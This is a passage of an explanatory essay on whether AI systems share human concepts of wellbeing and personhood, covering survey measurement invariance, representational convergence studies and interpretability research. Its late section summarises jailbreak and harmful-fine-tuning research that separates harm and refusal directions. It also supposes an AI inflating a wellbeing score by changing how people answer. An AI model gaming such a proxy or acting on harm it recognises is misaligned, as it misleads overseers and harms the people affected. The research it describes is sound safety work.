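1. *Configural invariance* means that the questions have the same structure in every group, so that, for example, two questions about friendship belong together in both Kenya and Japan.
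2. *Metric invariance* means that the loadings are also the same. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how closely satisfaction follows income in each country.
3. *Scalar invariance* means that the intercepts are the same as well, so equally well-off people give the same answers on average wherever they live. Comparisons of averages depend on this level.

Suppose two villages, Upton and Marsh, each have five people, whose true levels of wellbeing are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A survey asks how satisfied they are with their lives. People in Upton report their true levels, so their average is 8. People in Marsh think it boastful to claim a 10, so everyone answers one point lower and their average is 7. An extra point of wellbeing raises the answer by one point in both villages, so the loadings match. Only the intercepts differ (0 in Upton and −1 in Marsh), but anyone comparing the averages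 would wrongly conclude that people in Marsh are less satisfied.

The loadings would also differ if only the happiest people in Marsh understated their wellbeing. If those at 9 and 10 both answered 8, the village's answers would be 6, 7, 8, 8 and 8, with an average of 7.4. The best-fitting straight line would rise by only half a point for each point of wellbeing.

Researchers can't see anyone's true wellbeing, so they look for inconsistencies between answers to different questions. If people in Marsh marked down their satisfaction but answered questions about health and friends as people in Upton do, the test would detect the mismatch. But if they marked down every answer by a point, researchers couldn't tell from the test whether the villagers were being modest or were really worse off. So even full scalar invariance leaves some doubt about averages.

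That doubt applies to Japan, which came last in the Global Flourishing Study. VanderWeele and colleagues think its low scores don't come only from a habit of choosing the middle of the scale, because Japan also scores low on questions with only two possible answers. This rules out that habit as the full explanation, but modesty could still lower the scores, since a modest person might also say no to "Are you happy?"

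### Matching loadings, different intercepts

The most widely used measure of life satisfaction is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". In *Life satisfaction around the world*, Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025) tested it on 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. They split some nations by language, which gave them 72 groups.

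The structure was the same everywhere and the loadings were close to equal, but the intercepts differed. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and about 0.95 is good, the model scored 0.98 with only the structure held the same, 0.96 with equal loadings as well, and 0.85 with equal intercepts. All five statements were fully comparable in only seven of the 72 groups, including Cyprus, Serbia and English-speaking Canada.

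Swami and colleagues still compared averages. They left out three groups whose answers fitted the model badly or were unreliable, and required equal intercepts for only two statements. French-speaking Canada and Israel scored near the top, and Japan and Ukraine at the bottom. These comparisons depend heavily on those two statements, and the participants were mostly volunteers who answered online during the pandemic.

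The least comparable statement was "The conditions of my life are excellent". Some people may think a life can be satisfying without being excellent, or may not want excellence at all. Swami and colleagues also cite interviews in which Germans explained life satisfaction in terms of basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese participants mentioned good living conditions such as a high income. In another study, older men in Britain associated life satisfaction with contentment, and older men in India with closeness to their children.

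Language probably accounts for some of the problem. The intercepts differed between languages in all six countries where Swami and colleagues used more than one language, although the groups also differed in other ways. In Canada, the English speakers were 25 years old on average and the French speakers 38. The scale can work very well within one country. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* (Joshanloo, 2022) reports equal intercepts across gender, age, education and national background among 5,369 people in the Netherlands.

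Questionnaires with several parts give similar results. In *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele (2019) gave the twelve flourishing questions to almost 9,000 people: customers of a financial institution in the United States and garment workers in China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico. The same structure and loadings fit all five countries, but the researchers had to let the intercepts differ for the questions about health, meaning and character, which are half of the twelve.

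The health answers show how large the problem can be. Cambodian workers rated their health far higher than the Americans did, but a 60-year-old in Cambodia could expect 10.5 more healthy years, against 18.1 in the United States. Part of the gap in ratings is due to age, since the Cambodians were 25 on average and the Americans 46. Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues adjusted for age, but suspect that people also judge their health by different ideals.

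Intercepts can differ even between countries in the same region. *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index* covers 15 European countries. After the researchers dropped one of the index's five questions, the loadings were equivalent across countries but the intercepts were not.

For the natural abstraction argument, equal loadings matter more than equal intercepts. An AI could share our concept of wellbeing while scoring it differently, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers measure the same thing but give different numbers. But one formula converts every Celsius reading to Fahrenheit, whereas the shifts in these tests vary from question to question. If people in one country rate their health generously and their purpose strictly, and people in another do the reverse, no single conversion will make their scores agree.

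### Whether people want to be as happy as possible

On all these questionnaires, a higher score counts as better. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) asked whether people agree. They combined two datasets from 61 countries, in which participants completed the Satisfaction With Life Scale once for themselves and once as they thought an ideal or perfect person would.

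The larger set covered about 13,000 people in 49 countries, and 97% of them thought the ideal person would be at least a little happy. Only about 15% put the ideal at the top of the scale. About a quarter of the participants were below the maximum but did not want to be happier.

People's ideal level of satisfaction was higher in more "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. The correlation was 0.56, and 0.51 after Krys and colleagues controlled for actual satisfaction. Latin Americans and northwestern Europeans both reported high satisfaction, but Latin Americans set a lower ideal. Krys and colleagues connect the pattern to traditions that are wary of happiness. Some Japanese people fear that their happiness will trouble others, and Buddhist teaching treats craving as the source of suffering. Krys and colleagues also suggest, much more speculatively, that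 Western societies came to prize happiness because the Gulf Stream gave northwestern Europe an easy climate.

The villagers of Marsh would produce some of the same results. If nobody there ever chooses a 10, they won't choose it for the ideal person either. Adjusting for actual satisfaction removes some of this effect, because the same habit lowers both ratings. A "perfect person" is also an odd standard, because someone might imagine a saint who is dissatisfied with an unjust world and still want to be as happy as possible themselves.

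Even so, the results are a reason for caution about extreme optimization. An AI that raised everyone's happiness to the top of the scale might take many people past the point they regard as ideal.

### Balance and inner peace

Krys and colleagues want researchers to treat happiness as one part of wellbeing, alongside meaning, spirituality and harmony, which they define as a sense of balance. In its fieldwork for the Global Flourishing Study, Gallup asked about balance in life and inner peace, but the twelve-question index includes neither. On average across the countries, balance and inner peace increase with age, while life satisfaction dips slightly before it rises.

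A country's results for balance and peace can also differ from each other and from its results for other goods. VanderWeele and colleagues compared 47 indicators to find where each country did best and worst relative to the rest. Balance was among Spain's best indicators and peace was among its worst. Hong Kong did relatively well on both but badly on love and on contentment with relationships. An index that included balance and peace would therefore rank some countries differently. The answers measure how much balance people feel they have, but not what they would give up for more of it.

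### One quantity or many goods

People who report good friendships also tend to report good health, a sense of purpose and satisfaction with their lives. These answers may all reflect a single underlying quantity, just as thermometers in the same room give similar readings because they respond to the same temperature. Alternatively, health, friendship and purpose could be separate goods that support each other, as in Bishop's network theory.

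If wellbeing is a single quantity, it would be something like a natural latent, because it would explain why the survey answers correlate and each answer would help to reveal it. If wellbeing is a set of separate goods, an AI could learn all of them and how they affect one another without finding one thing called wellbeing.

Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025) compared several models using the first wave of the Global Flourishing Study in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*. In their network model, two questions are directly linked only if their answers still correlate after the model accounts for the other ten. For example, purpose and life satisfaction correlate at 0.41, but this correlation disappears once the model includes the other answers, especially whether people feel that what they do is worthwhile.

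The network model fitted best, but it left out only five of the 66 possible links, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. A model with one underlying quantity and fewer direct links fitted almost as well and did better on a score that penalizes complexity, though the software had trouble fitting it. A model with six areas under one overall quantity also met the usual standards. The comparison therefore does little to show which explanation is right.

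Other results in the same paper are some evidence against there being a single quantity. The pooled network accounts for only 42% of the variation in a typical answer, even when it uses all eleven other answers. Some of the rest is noise, since people answer a single question carelessly or differently from day to day, but some probably reflects real differences between the goods.

The strength of the connections also varies by country. The average correlation between answers is 0.67 in Hong Kong and 0.22 in Egypt. Squared, these correlations mean that one answer accounts for about 45% of the variation in another in Hong Kong and about 5% in Egypt. A single number would therefore summarize someone's answers fairly well in Hong Kong and very poorly in Egypt. Part of this difference could come from people who choose the same number for every question. The direct link between mental health and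 life satisfaction is 0.18 in Poland but not reliably different from zero in Kenya or South Africa.

A survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that good things will be correlated. Later waves will show whether people with better friendships one year have better health the next. An experiment would be more convincing. If curing people's back pain also improved their friendships, that would suggest the goods support each other.

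### Questionnaires with the same authors

Agreement between questionnaires would be stronger evidence if different people had designed them independently. Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard proposed the twelve flourishing questions, helped test them in five countries, co-directs the Global Flourishing Study and co-wrote the network analysis. Researchers developed the index in the United States and then translated it, according to *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany*. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Krys and colleagues used to measure ideals, also began in the United States, with college students and older people.

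Translation also creates some of the agreement. Translators try to preserve the meaning of each question, so when answers to two questions about friendship correlate in every country, the correlation partly reflects the translators' success. VanderWeele and colleagues also built the index from areas where they expected cultures to agree. They left out spiritual wellbeing because its meaning differs between religions, and community wellbeing because people disagree about what makes a good community or government. This is a sensible way to design an international survey, but it makes the later agreement less surprising.

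Studies of folk biology tested convergence with a better method. Diamond started with the Fore's own names for birds and then compared them with scientific species. A similar study of wellbeing would ask people in each country to say in their own words what makes a life go well, and only then look for common themes. The Global Flourishing Study did some work of this kind. More than 150 scholars commented on a draft in response to an open invitation, and researchers interviewed people in every participating country about how they understood some of the questions.

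The surveys could still have failed. If friendship or purpose had meant nothing to people in Tanzania, for example, their answers would have been close to random. But the surveys mostly worked, and in the network that pools all 22 countries, every reliable link between two goods is positive. This is fairly good evidence that people everywhere recognize health, friendship, purpose and enough money as parts of a good life. That fits Wentworth's corrected claim that the things people value are natural abstractions.

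But the answers don't determine how much each good should count. The index gives every question the same weight, and VanderWeele and colleagues admit that any such index is somewhat arbitrary. India fell seven places when the weight of the money questions rose from zero to one sixth. An AI that learned about wellbeing from these surveys would have to choose its own weights or copy the researchers'.

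The score is also only a proxy for how people are doing. An AI could raise Marsh's average by one point without improving anyone's life, by persuading the villagers to answer the way people in Upton do.

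## Tests of whether separately trained neural networks form the same concepts

Everyone who answers a wellbeing survey has a human brain, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other kinds of learner. Neural networks are more useful here, partly because researchers can look inside them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior member of the team, says language and vision models agree "because they're both shadows of the same world".

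If the hypothesis is right, it supports only the first of the three steps in the argument for inherited care, which is that capable learners come to share concepts.

### Comparing two networks on five items

A network represents each input internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers can't compare these lists directly, because the twelfth number in one network doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another. Instead, they compare which inputs each network represents similarly. For example, if one network produces similar lists for a baby and a doll, they check whether the other does too.

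The *neighbor measure* takes each item, finds the k items closest to it in each network, and counts how many appear on both lists:

score for one item = number of shared neighbors / k

The overall score is the average across items. Suppose a vision network and a language network each place five items along a line, and k is 2. (Real networks use thousands of dimensions.)

| Item | Position, vision | Nearest two, vision | Position, language | Nearest two, language | Shared |
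|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | Baby, doll | 0 | Baby, chimpanzee | 1 of 2 |
| Baby | 2 | Doll, woman | 1 | Woman, chimpanzee | 1 of 2 |
| Doll | 3 | Baby, woman | 6 | Chimpanzee, baby | 1 of 2 |
| Chimpanzee | 7 | Doll, baby | 4 | Doll, baby | 2 of 2 |
| Kettle | 13 | Chimpanzee, doll | 13 | Doll, chimpanzee | 2 of 2 |

The networks share seven of ten neighbors, so the score is 0.7. That is only 0.2 above chance, since picking each item's two neighbors at random from the other four items would give 0.5 on average.

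*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares overall geometry. It takes the similarity between every pair of items within each network, near or far, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the two networks' similarities match. For items on a line, the standard version equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, here 0.83.

The two measures can rank the same pairs of arrangements differently. If the kettle moves from 13 to 100 in the vision network, every item keeps the same two neighbors, so the old and new arrangements have a perfect neighbor score. But their CKA is only 0.80, which is lower than the CKA between the vision and language networks, even though three in ten neighbors differ between those networks.

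### The first evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks represented images more similarly. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbors in the two kinds of model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbors matched those in the vision models.

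The highest score was 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but it is far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences. They found only a very weak trend with CKA, which they considered too strict for their purposes because the exact difference between two very dissimilar things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

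"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, and a larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions. Wentworth's argument instead relies on limited capacity, which forces a network to drop detail. The two arguments are compatible if large networks still prefer simple summaries when they have room for complicated ones.

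Huh and colleagues also proved convergence for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. They considered networks that learn which things tend to occur close together. With enough data, such a network represents two things, a and b, so that

similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

According to the proof, if dogs and leashes occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, a network will give them a similarity of log 8 plus a constant, whether it learned from photographs or text. The proof doesn't apply directly to real pictures, which have many possible captions and contain details that no caption mentions. *Reality and Practice*, a philosophical response, accepts the evidence of convergence but objects that the mathematics concerns only patterns of co-occurrence in data. On that reading, one can accept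 the convergence without also claiming that networks are approaching reality itself.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two reasons larger networks can seem more alike than they are. Larger networks use more numbers to represent each item, which raises CKA, a measure of similarity, even between unrelated representations. They also have more layers, which gives them more chances of a close match by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

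To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer matched them, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below zero counted as zero. An observed score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.25.

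Before this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86. The correction lowered it to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly match in which items they place close together, but not in distances or overall layout.

Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the layers that would match best by chance, which are those whose activity varies in the most independent directions. If such layers become more common as models grow, the correction lowers the larger models' similarity scores more and can hide a real increase in similarity.

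Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models. The correction greatly weakened, removed or reversed the CKA trend in three of them. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation with model size went from 0.68 to −0.85. In the fourth family, Pythia, the trend hardly changed. When they compared layers chosen in advance instead of the best-matching ones, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families.

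This is a good reason to doubt that global convergence has disappeared, but weak evidence that it exists. Two of the model families had only three sizes, and Shi and colleagues say the question remains open. They also found that the results depend on how researchers prepare the numbers. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme values before comparing networks. Without that trimming, the trends at the middle layers of one family, BLOOMZ, reversed for both CKA and the neighbor measure. So even the neighbor trend, which survived the correction for chance, is less secure than it first appeared.

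### Broad categories and fine distinctions

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbors may be a bus and a motorcycle because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both are good matches, but the two models have chosen different pictures.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model and a language model. Agreement fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that the two types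 of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

Shi and colleagues point out that comparing ten neighbors is a stricter test in a larger collection, so some of the fall comes from the change of scale. Their results suggest that the fall also reflects a real difference between vision and language. When they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, typical agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while agreement between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed.

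*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that researchers had confused two distinctions: whether a measure is local or global, and whether it uses exact distances. The neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two distinctions, the paper used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It linked all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of connections and checked which links appeared in both networks. In the five-item example, the two networks share two of four links (woman to baby, and doll to chimpanzee). With real models, agreement on both links and neighbors rose with ability. Both trends weakened as distances were required to match more closely.

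They concluded that networks converge on which things are related, even at a global scale. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the new measure mostly measures the same thing as the old one.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that this pattern arises because networks agree on which attributes a thing has but weight those attributes differently. Things that share many attributes end up close together in any good network, while the exact distances depend on the weights. If this is right, networks resemble people answering wellbeing surveys, who recognize the same goods but may disagree about how much each one counts.

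### Untrained networks that look alike

Networks can get high similarity scores without sharing concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in science, mathematics and common sense. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while untrained versions with random connections scored 0.864. The neighbor measure was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained models.

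Usama and Chang conclude that the models start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar. Chance may inflate the CKA figures, but it can't explain the neighbor scores, since random guessing would score below 0.01. More likely, untrained networks of similar design transform the same text in similar ways, so two problems with similar wording stay close together in both. The similarity comes from the input and the design, as it does for the face-selective units in untrained vision networks.

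A different choice of layers might reverse the result of this comparison, because the trained models' scores ranged from almost zero at the first layer to 0.944 in the middle. The explanation is also harder to apply to pictures and captions, because nothing in an untrained network connects a photograph of a dog to the word "dog". The experiment shows that raw similarity between language models is poor evidence of shared concepts, but it is a weaker objection to the agreement between vision and language.

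Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most of them got right (0.830), though the opposite was true in mathematics. Similarity between two networks may therefore come from shared errors.

### Networks that predict the effects of actions

People learn partly by acting and seeing what happens, which networks trained only on pictures or text don't do. A *world model* comes closer to this, because it learns to predict how its surroundings will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested such models on five simulated tasks, including finding a way through a maze and moving a rope.

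Each model had a vision network that other researchers had already trained, which stayed fixed, and a predictor that learned the effects of actions. Li and colleagues varied the vision network but kept the predictor's design the same. They then measured neighbor agreement between the predictors and one that had performed well.

Early in training, the predictors usually agreed less than their vision networks did, so they had not simply copied that agreement. By the tenth round of training, the predictors' agreement had often risen again, especially when the vision network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Agreement stayed low for a predictor attached to ResNet, an older design.

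Li and colleagues attribute the difference to design, but it could also be due to ability. The ResNet version did worst on four of the five tasks, and the original hypothesis predicts that weaker models will converge less. Either way, this is some of the better evidence that learning to predict the same world pushes networks toward similar representations. But the predictors shared a design, the vision networks had learned from existing images, and none of the simulated worlds contained people.

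### Shared data and shared designs

Neural networks may form the same concepts because they have similar training data and designs. Nearly all the language and vision models in these tests learned from things people wrote, photographed or selected, and most are transformers. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that a network with very different data or a different design would form those concepts.

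Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who worked with Koepke, disputes the idea that comparing vision and language models avoids this problem because text and pictures are such different kinds of data. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce the broad agreement they found.

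Usama and Chang cite a 2025 paper by Zeyu Li and colleagues as showing that overlap in datasets and tasks makes networks similar. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, match more closely in how they represent common English words than in how they represent rare ones. Networks can also pick up facts about human bodies from text that people wrote. Huh and colleagues report that language models, which cannot see, arrange color words roughly as human vision arranges colors.

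Researchers have also tested models trained on data that depends less on how people describe the world. According to Envisioning's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a December 2025 study compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found convergence within limits set by their training data.

Shared design also accounts for some of the similarity, as the untrained networks show. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans, and that the available hardware favors some designs over others. Both could make networks more alike, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

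These explanations are hard to separate from the influence of the world itself. People photograph dogs with leashes because dogs often wear leashes, so a network that learns this from photographs has learned something about both the people and the dogs. A better test would compare networks with very different designs, trained on recordings that nobody had selected or described. Until someone does this, the agreement between networks is only modest evidence about all possible minds, because an alien or a machine that had never used human data might form quite different concepts.

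Networks may share categories because they were all trained on human data, but this matters much less for inherited care, since an AI that picks up care from us has learned from such data too. If this explanation is right, the next network trained on our writing and photographs will probably learn the same categories, which is a reason to expect its concept of "human" to be close to ours.

However, this explanation applies less to a system the more it learns from trial and error. Human data also contains far more about ordinary people than about brain emulations or embryo models. If the result about common and rare words extends to whole subjects, networks will agree less about these hard cases than about ordinary people.

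### General agreement and particular concepts

A similarity score averages over many items, so it can be high even if the networks differ on the few that matter most. In the five-item example, the networks match completely on the kettle and the chimpanzee but only half match on the woman and the baby. Wikipedia pictures and captions cover a huge range of subjects, so a score for all of them can't show whether two networks have the same boundary for "human". Networks that share broad categories could still differ on whether "human" includes a lifelike doll or a patient after brain death.

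"Wellbeing" is harder still to test, because much of it doesn't show in a picture. Huh and colleagues admit that no image can easily convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that two networks can't converge on information that only one of them has. A photograph of Martin smiling would look much the same whether his contentment came from the boat club or from an implant. A language model could learn the difference from text, but its agreement with a vision model wouldn't show how it classified the two lives.

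Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic problem, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse". Finding exactly the same pattern in a second network would not settle which. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the pattern. Networks that agree about every ordinary person could likewise be tracking different things.

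Networks can also represent a situation similarly and then process it differently. Usama and Chang estimated the layer at which each model's activity first showed whether it would answer correctly. The models' average similarity (CKA) was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They did not test questions about how to treat people. If the same drop occurs on those questions, two AIs could represent an injured man in nearly the same way and still treat him very differently.

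## How language models represent people, welfare and harm

Researchers have to look inside a single model to learn whether its representation of an injured man affects how it treats him. Comparing two networks can't show this, and a model's answers are a poor guide to the categories it uses. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about a wide range of things. It divided natural objects fairly consistently into living and non-living ones. But in a single conversation it answered both that national flags have physical and abstract characteristics and that a flag is physical and not abstract.

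### Probes, steering and features

Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read a piece of information from the numbers with which a model represents each word. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per word, with "nurse" at (3, 1) and "kettle" at (1, 3). Subtracting "kettle" from "nurse" gives (2, −2), a *direction* that points from things toward people. The probe multiplies a word's numbers by this direction and adds the results:

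nurse: (3 × 2) + (1 × −2) = 4

kettle: (1 × 2) + (3 × −2) = −4

A positive score means "person". Real models use thousands of numbers per word, and researchers average over many examples to find a direction.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Similarly, someone could estimate how busy a hospital is by counting the cars outside, but removing the cars would not change the number of patients. Researchers therefore also try *steering*, in which they change the activity while the model runs and check whether its behavior changes accordingly. Adding (2, −2) to "kettle" gives (3, 1), the toy model's numbers for "nurse". If the model then wrote that the kettle was tired after its shift, that would be good evidence that it uses the direction.

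Probes can find only what researchers thought to label. Another method trains a second network, without labels, to break the model's activity down into recurring patterns called *features*. People still have to work out what each feature means. Researchers usually study directions and features instead of neurons, the model's individual units, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, though researchers disagree about how common this is.

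### People's names

With enough labeled examples, a probe can learn to pick out people from patterns that hardly matter to the model. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, avoided this by withholding the labels. They told their probe only whether a phrase was a "named entity", a group that includes people, places, organizations, dates and quantities. The probe had 32 unlabeled classes and gave each phrase a score, s, in every class:

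P(named entity) = σ(log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s₃₂))

Here σ converts any number into a probability. A phrase counts as a named entity if it scores highly in at least one class. The probe is trained without labels for these classes, so if one of them contains mostly people, the distinction between people and other named entities must already be prominent in the model.

In ELMo, a language model from 2018, the classes matched people's names well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. BERT, a larger model, scored only 0.48 and tended to group people with countries and nationalities, though it did much better than ELMo on dates. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may do worse on people because it splits rare words, including many names, into pieces. They also warn that their method can miss categories that a model has.

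This early result showed that a model could form a category for people's names without anyone labeling them. But a name can belong to a living woman, a dead king or a character in a novel, and an AI that cared about people would need to tell these apart.

### People and things

*Animacy* is closer to what matters about people. It means roughly whether something is alive, can feel or can act on purpose. In 2017, researchers had trouble recovering it from word embeddings. By 2023, others had found that language models respond to it and even adjust when a text treats an ordinary object as alive. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) recount this history in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* and look for the parts of a model responsible for this behavior.

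Researchers gave pairs of unfinished English sentences to GPT-2 Small and to three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For example, the missing word probably names a person, such as an engineer, if the sentence is about a bridge being inspected, and a thing, such as a storm, if it is about the bridge being flooded. For each sentence, the researchers measured how much more likely a model rated several hundred nouns for people than several hundred nouns for things. The models got both sentences right in 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

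Using pairs that a model got right, they ran it on the "flooded" sentence but replaced the activity in some of its internal connections with activity from the "inspected" sentence. Then they measured how much of the preference for people came back:

recovery = (score after replacement − "flooded" score) / ("inspected" score − "flooded" score)

For example, if the scores are +2 for "inspected", −2 for "flooded" and +1.4 after the replacement, the recovery is 3.4 / 4, or 0.85. Qwen reached 0.85 with 1.74% of its connections, while the other models needed 7% to 13%. Disabling the 20 most important connections cut recovery below 0.1 in every model, and disabling random ones did much less damage. The models therefore use the distinction between people and things to choose their next word. This distinction depends on more of the network than simpler abilities do, such as recalling a country's capital.

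The same connections worked less well on other material. With new sentences but the same nouns, their accuracy ranged from 95% in GPT-2 to 33% in Qwen. With the original sentences but names in place of the nouns, accuracy was between 69% and 89%. When Punzo and colleagues changed both, it fell to between 5% and 52%. The complete models still got at least 84% right, so other parts of each model must handle those cases. If developers used one type of sentence to find the connections for "person" and tied an AI's care to them, that care might not extend to people described in other types of sentence.

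Every animate noun in the main test referred to a person, so the results don't show how these models separate people from animals.

### Animals and everyday objects

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) includes animals among its 1,854 objects, which range from almonds to satellites. People, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision each picked the odd one out from sets of three objects about 4.7 million times. From these choices, the researchers derived 66 dimensions for people and for each model, such as how closely an object is related to food. People and both models shared 38 of them.

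Animals were among the shared dimensions, but the models divided them differently. GPT-3.5 had one dimension for wild animals and another for livestock. Gemini had one for insects, which combined two separate human dimensions, "animal-related" and "disgusting". This illustrates how a model can learn people's feelings about a group of creatures as part of its concept of them. The study provides much less evidence about how models represent people, because most of the objects were things rather than people.

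These dimensions come from the models' answers, and a model can answer like a person while representing things differently inside. Du and colleagues compared the similarities implied by an open model's choices with those in its internal activity, and found a correlation of only 0.38. The choices of this model, Qwen2-VL, matched human judgments much better (0.70) than its internal activity did (0.42). But the researchers took that activity only from the part of the model that processes images, so other layers might have matched better.

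*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that, among concepts derived from language models, human body parts were closer to manufactured objects than other animals were. This may be because people often write about hands and feet together with tools and shoes. The finding is a mild version of the old worry that an AI might mistake phones for parts of people.

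### Harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers had found a direction in the models' activations that controls refusal, and many assumed that it also represented harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

Researchers measured models' activity at the last word of the user's request and again at the last marker before the reply. The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. When a model was about to accept a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request still resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but by the last marker it resembled the activity for requests the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. So the models represented harm at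 the end of the request and the decision to refuse at the last marker before the reply.

Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering along the harm direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", which is the opposite of a refusal, while steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". In a comment on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers wrote that steering can give mixed results, and that the model sometimes ignores the extra question and declines to answer.

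Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its reply. It proposes further training to tie the two directions together.

When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of harm hardly changed, but it no longer stopped them from helping. This result matters most for inherited care because it suggests that an AI could keep an accurate concept of human welfare long after it had stopped acting on it.

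A detector that used the surviving signal inside Qwen2 was 75% accurate on harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques. Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe requests, was 17.8% accurate.

It is less clear that the direction represents harm to people. The researchers found it by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, so it might represent something closer to "what an assistant should not help with". Besides lethal acts such as poisoning a reservoir, that category includes pirating a film, which would not kill anyone.

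### Values in descriptions, stories and choices

A model might be able to define equality without recognizing it in a story or acting on it. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these abilities are connected in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

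For each value, the researchers collected 800 short passages, half about the value and half unrelated. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind, and the researchers trained a probe to predict those scores from a model's activity. In most models, the probes worked best in the middle layers.

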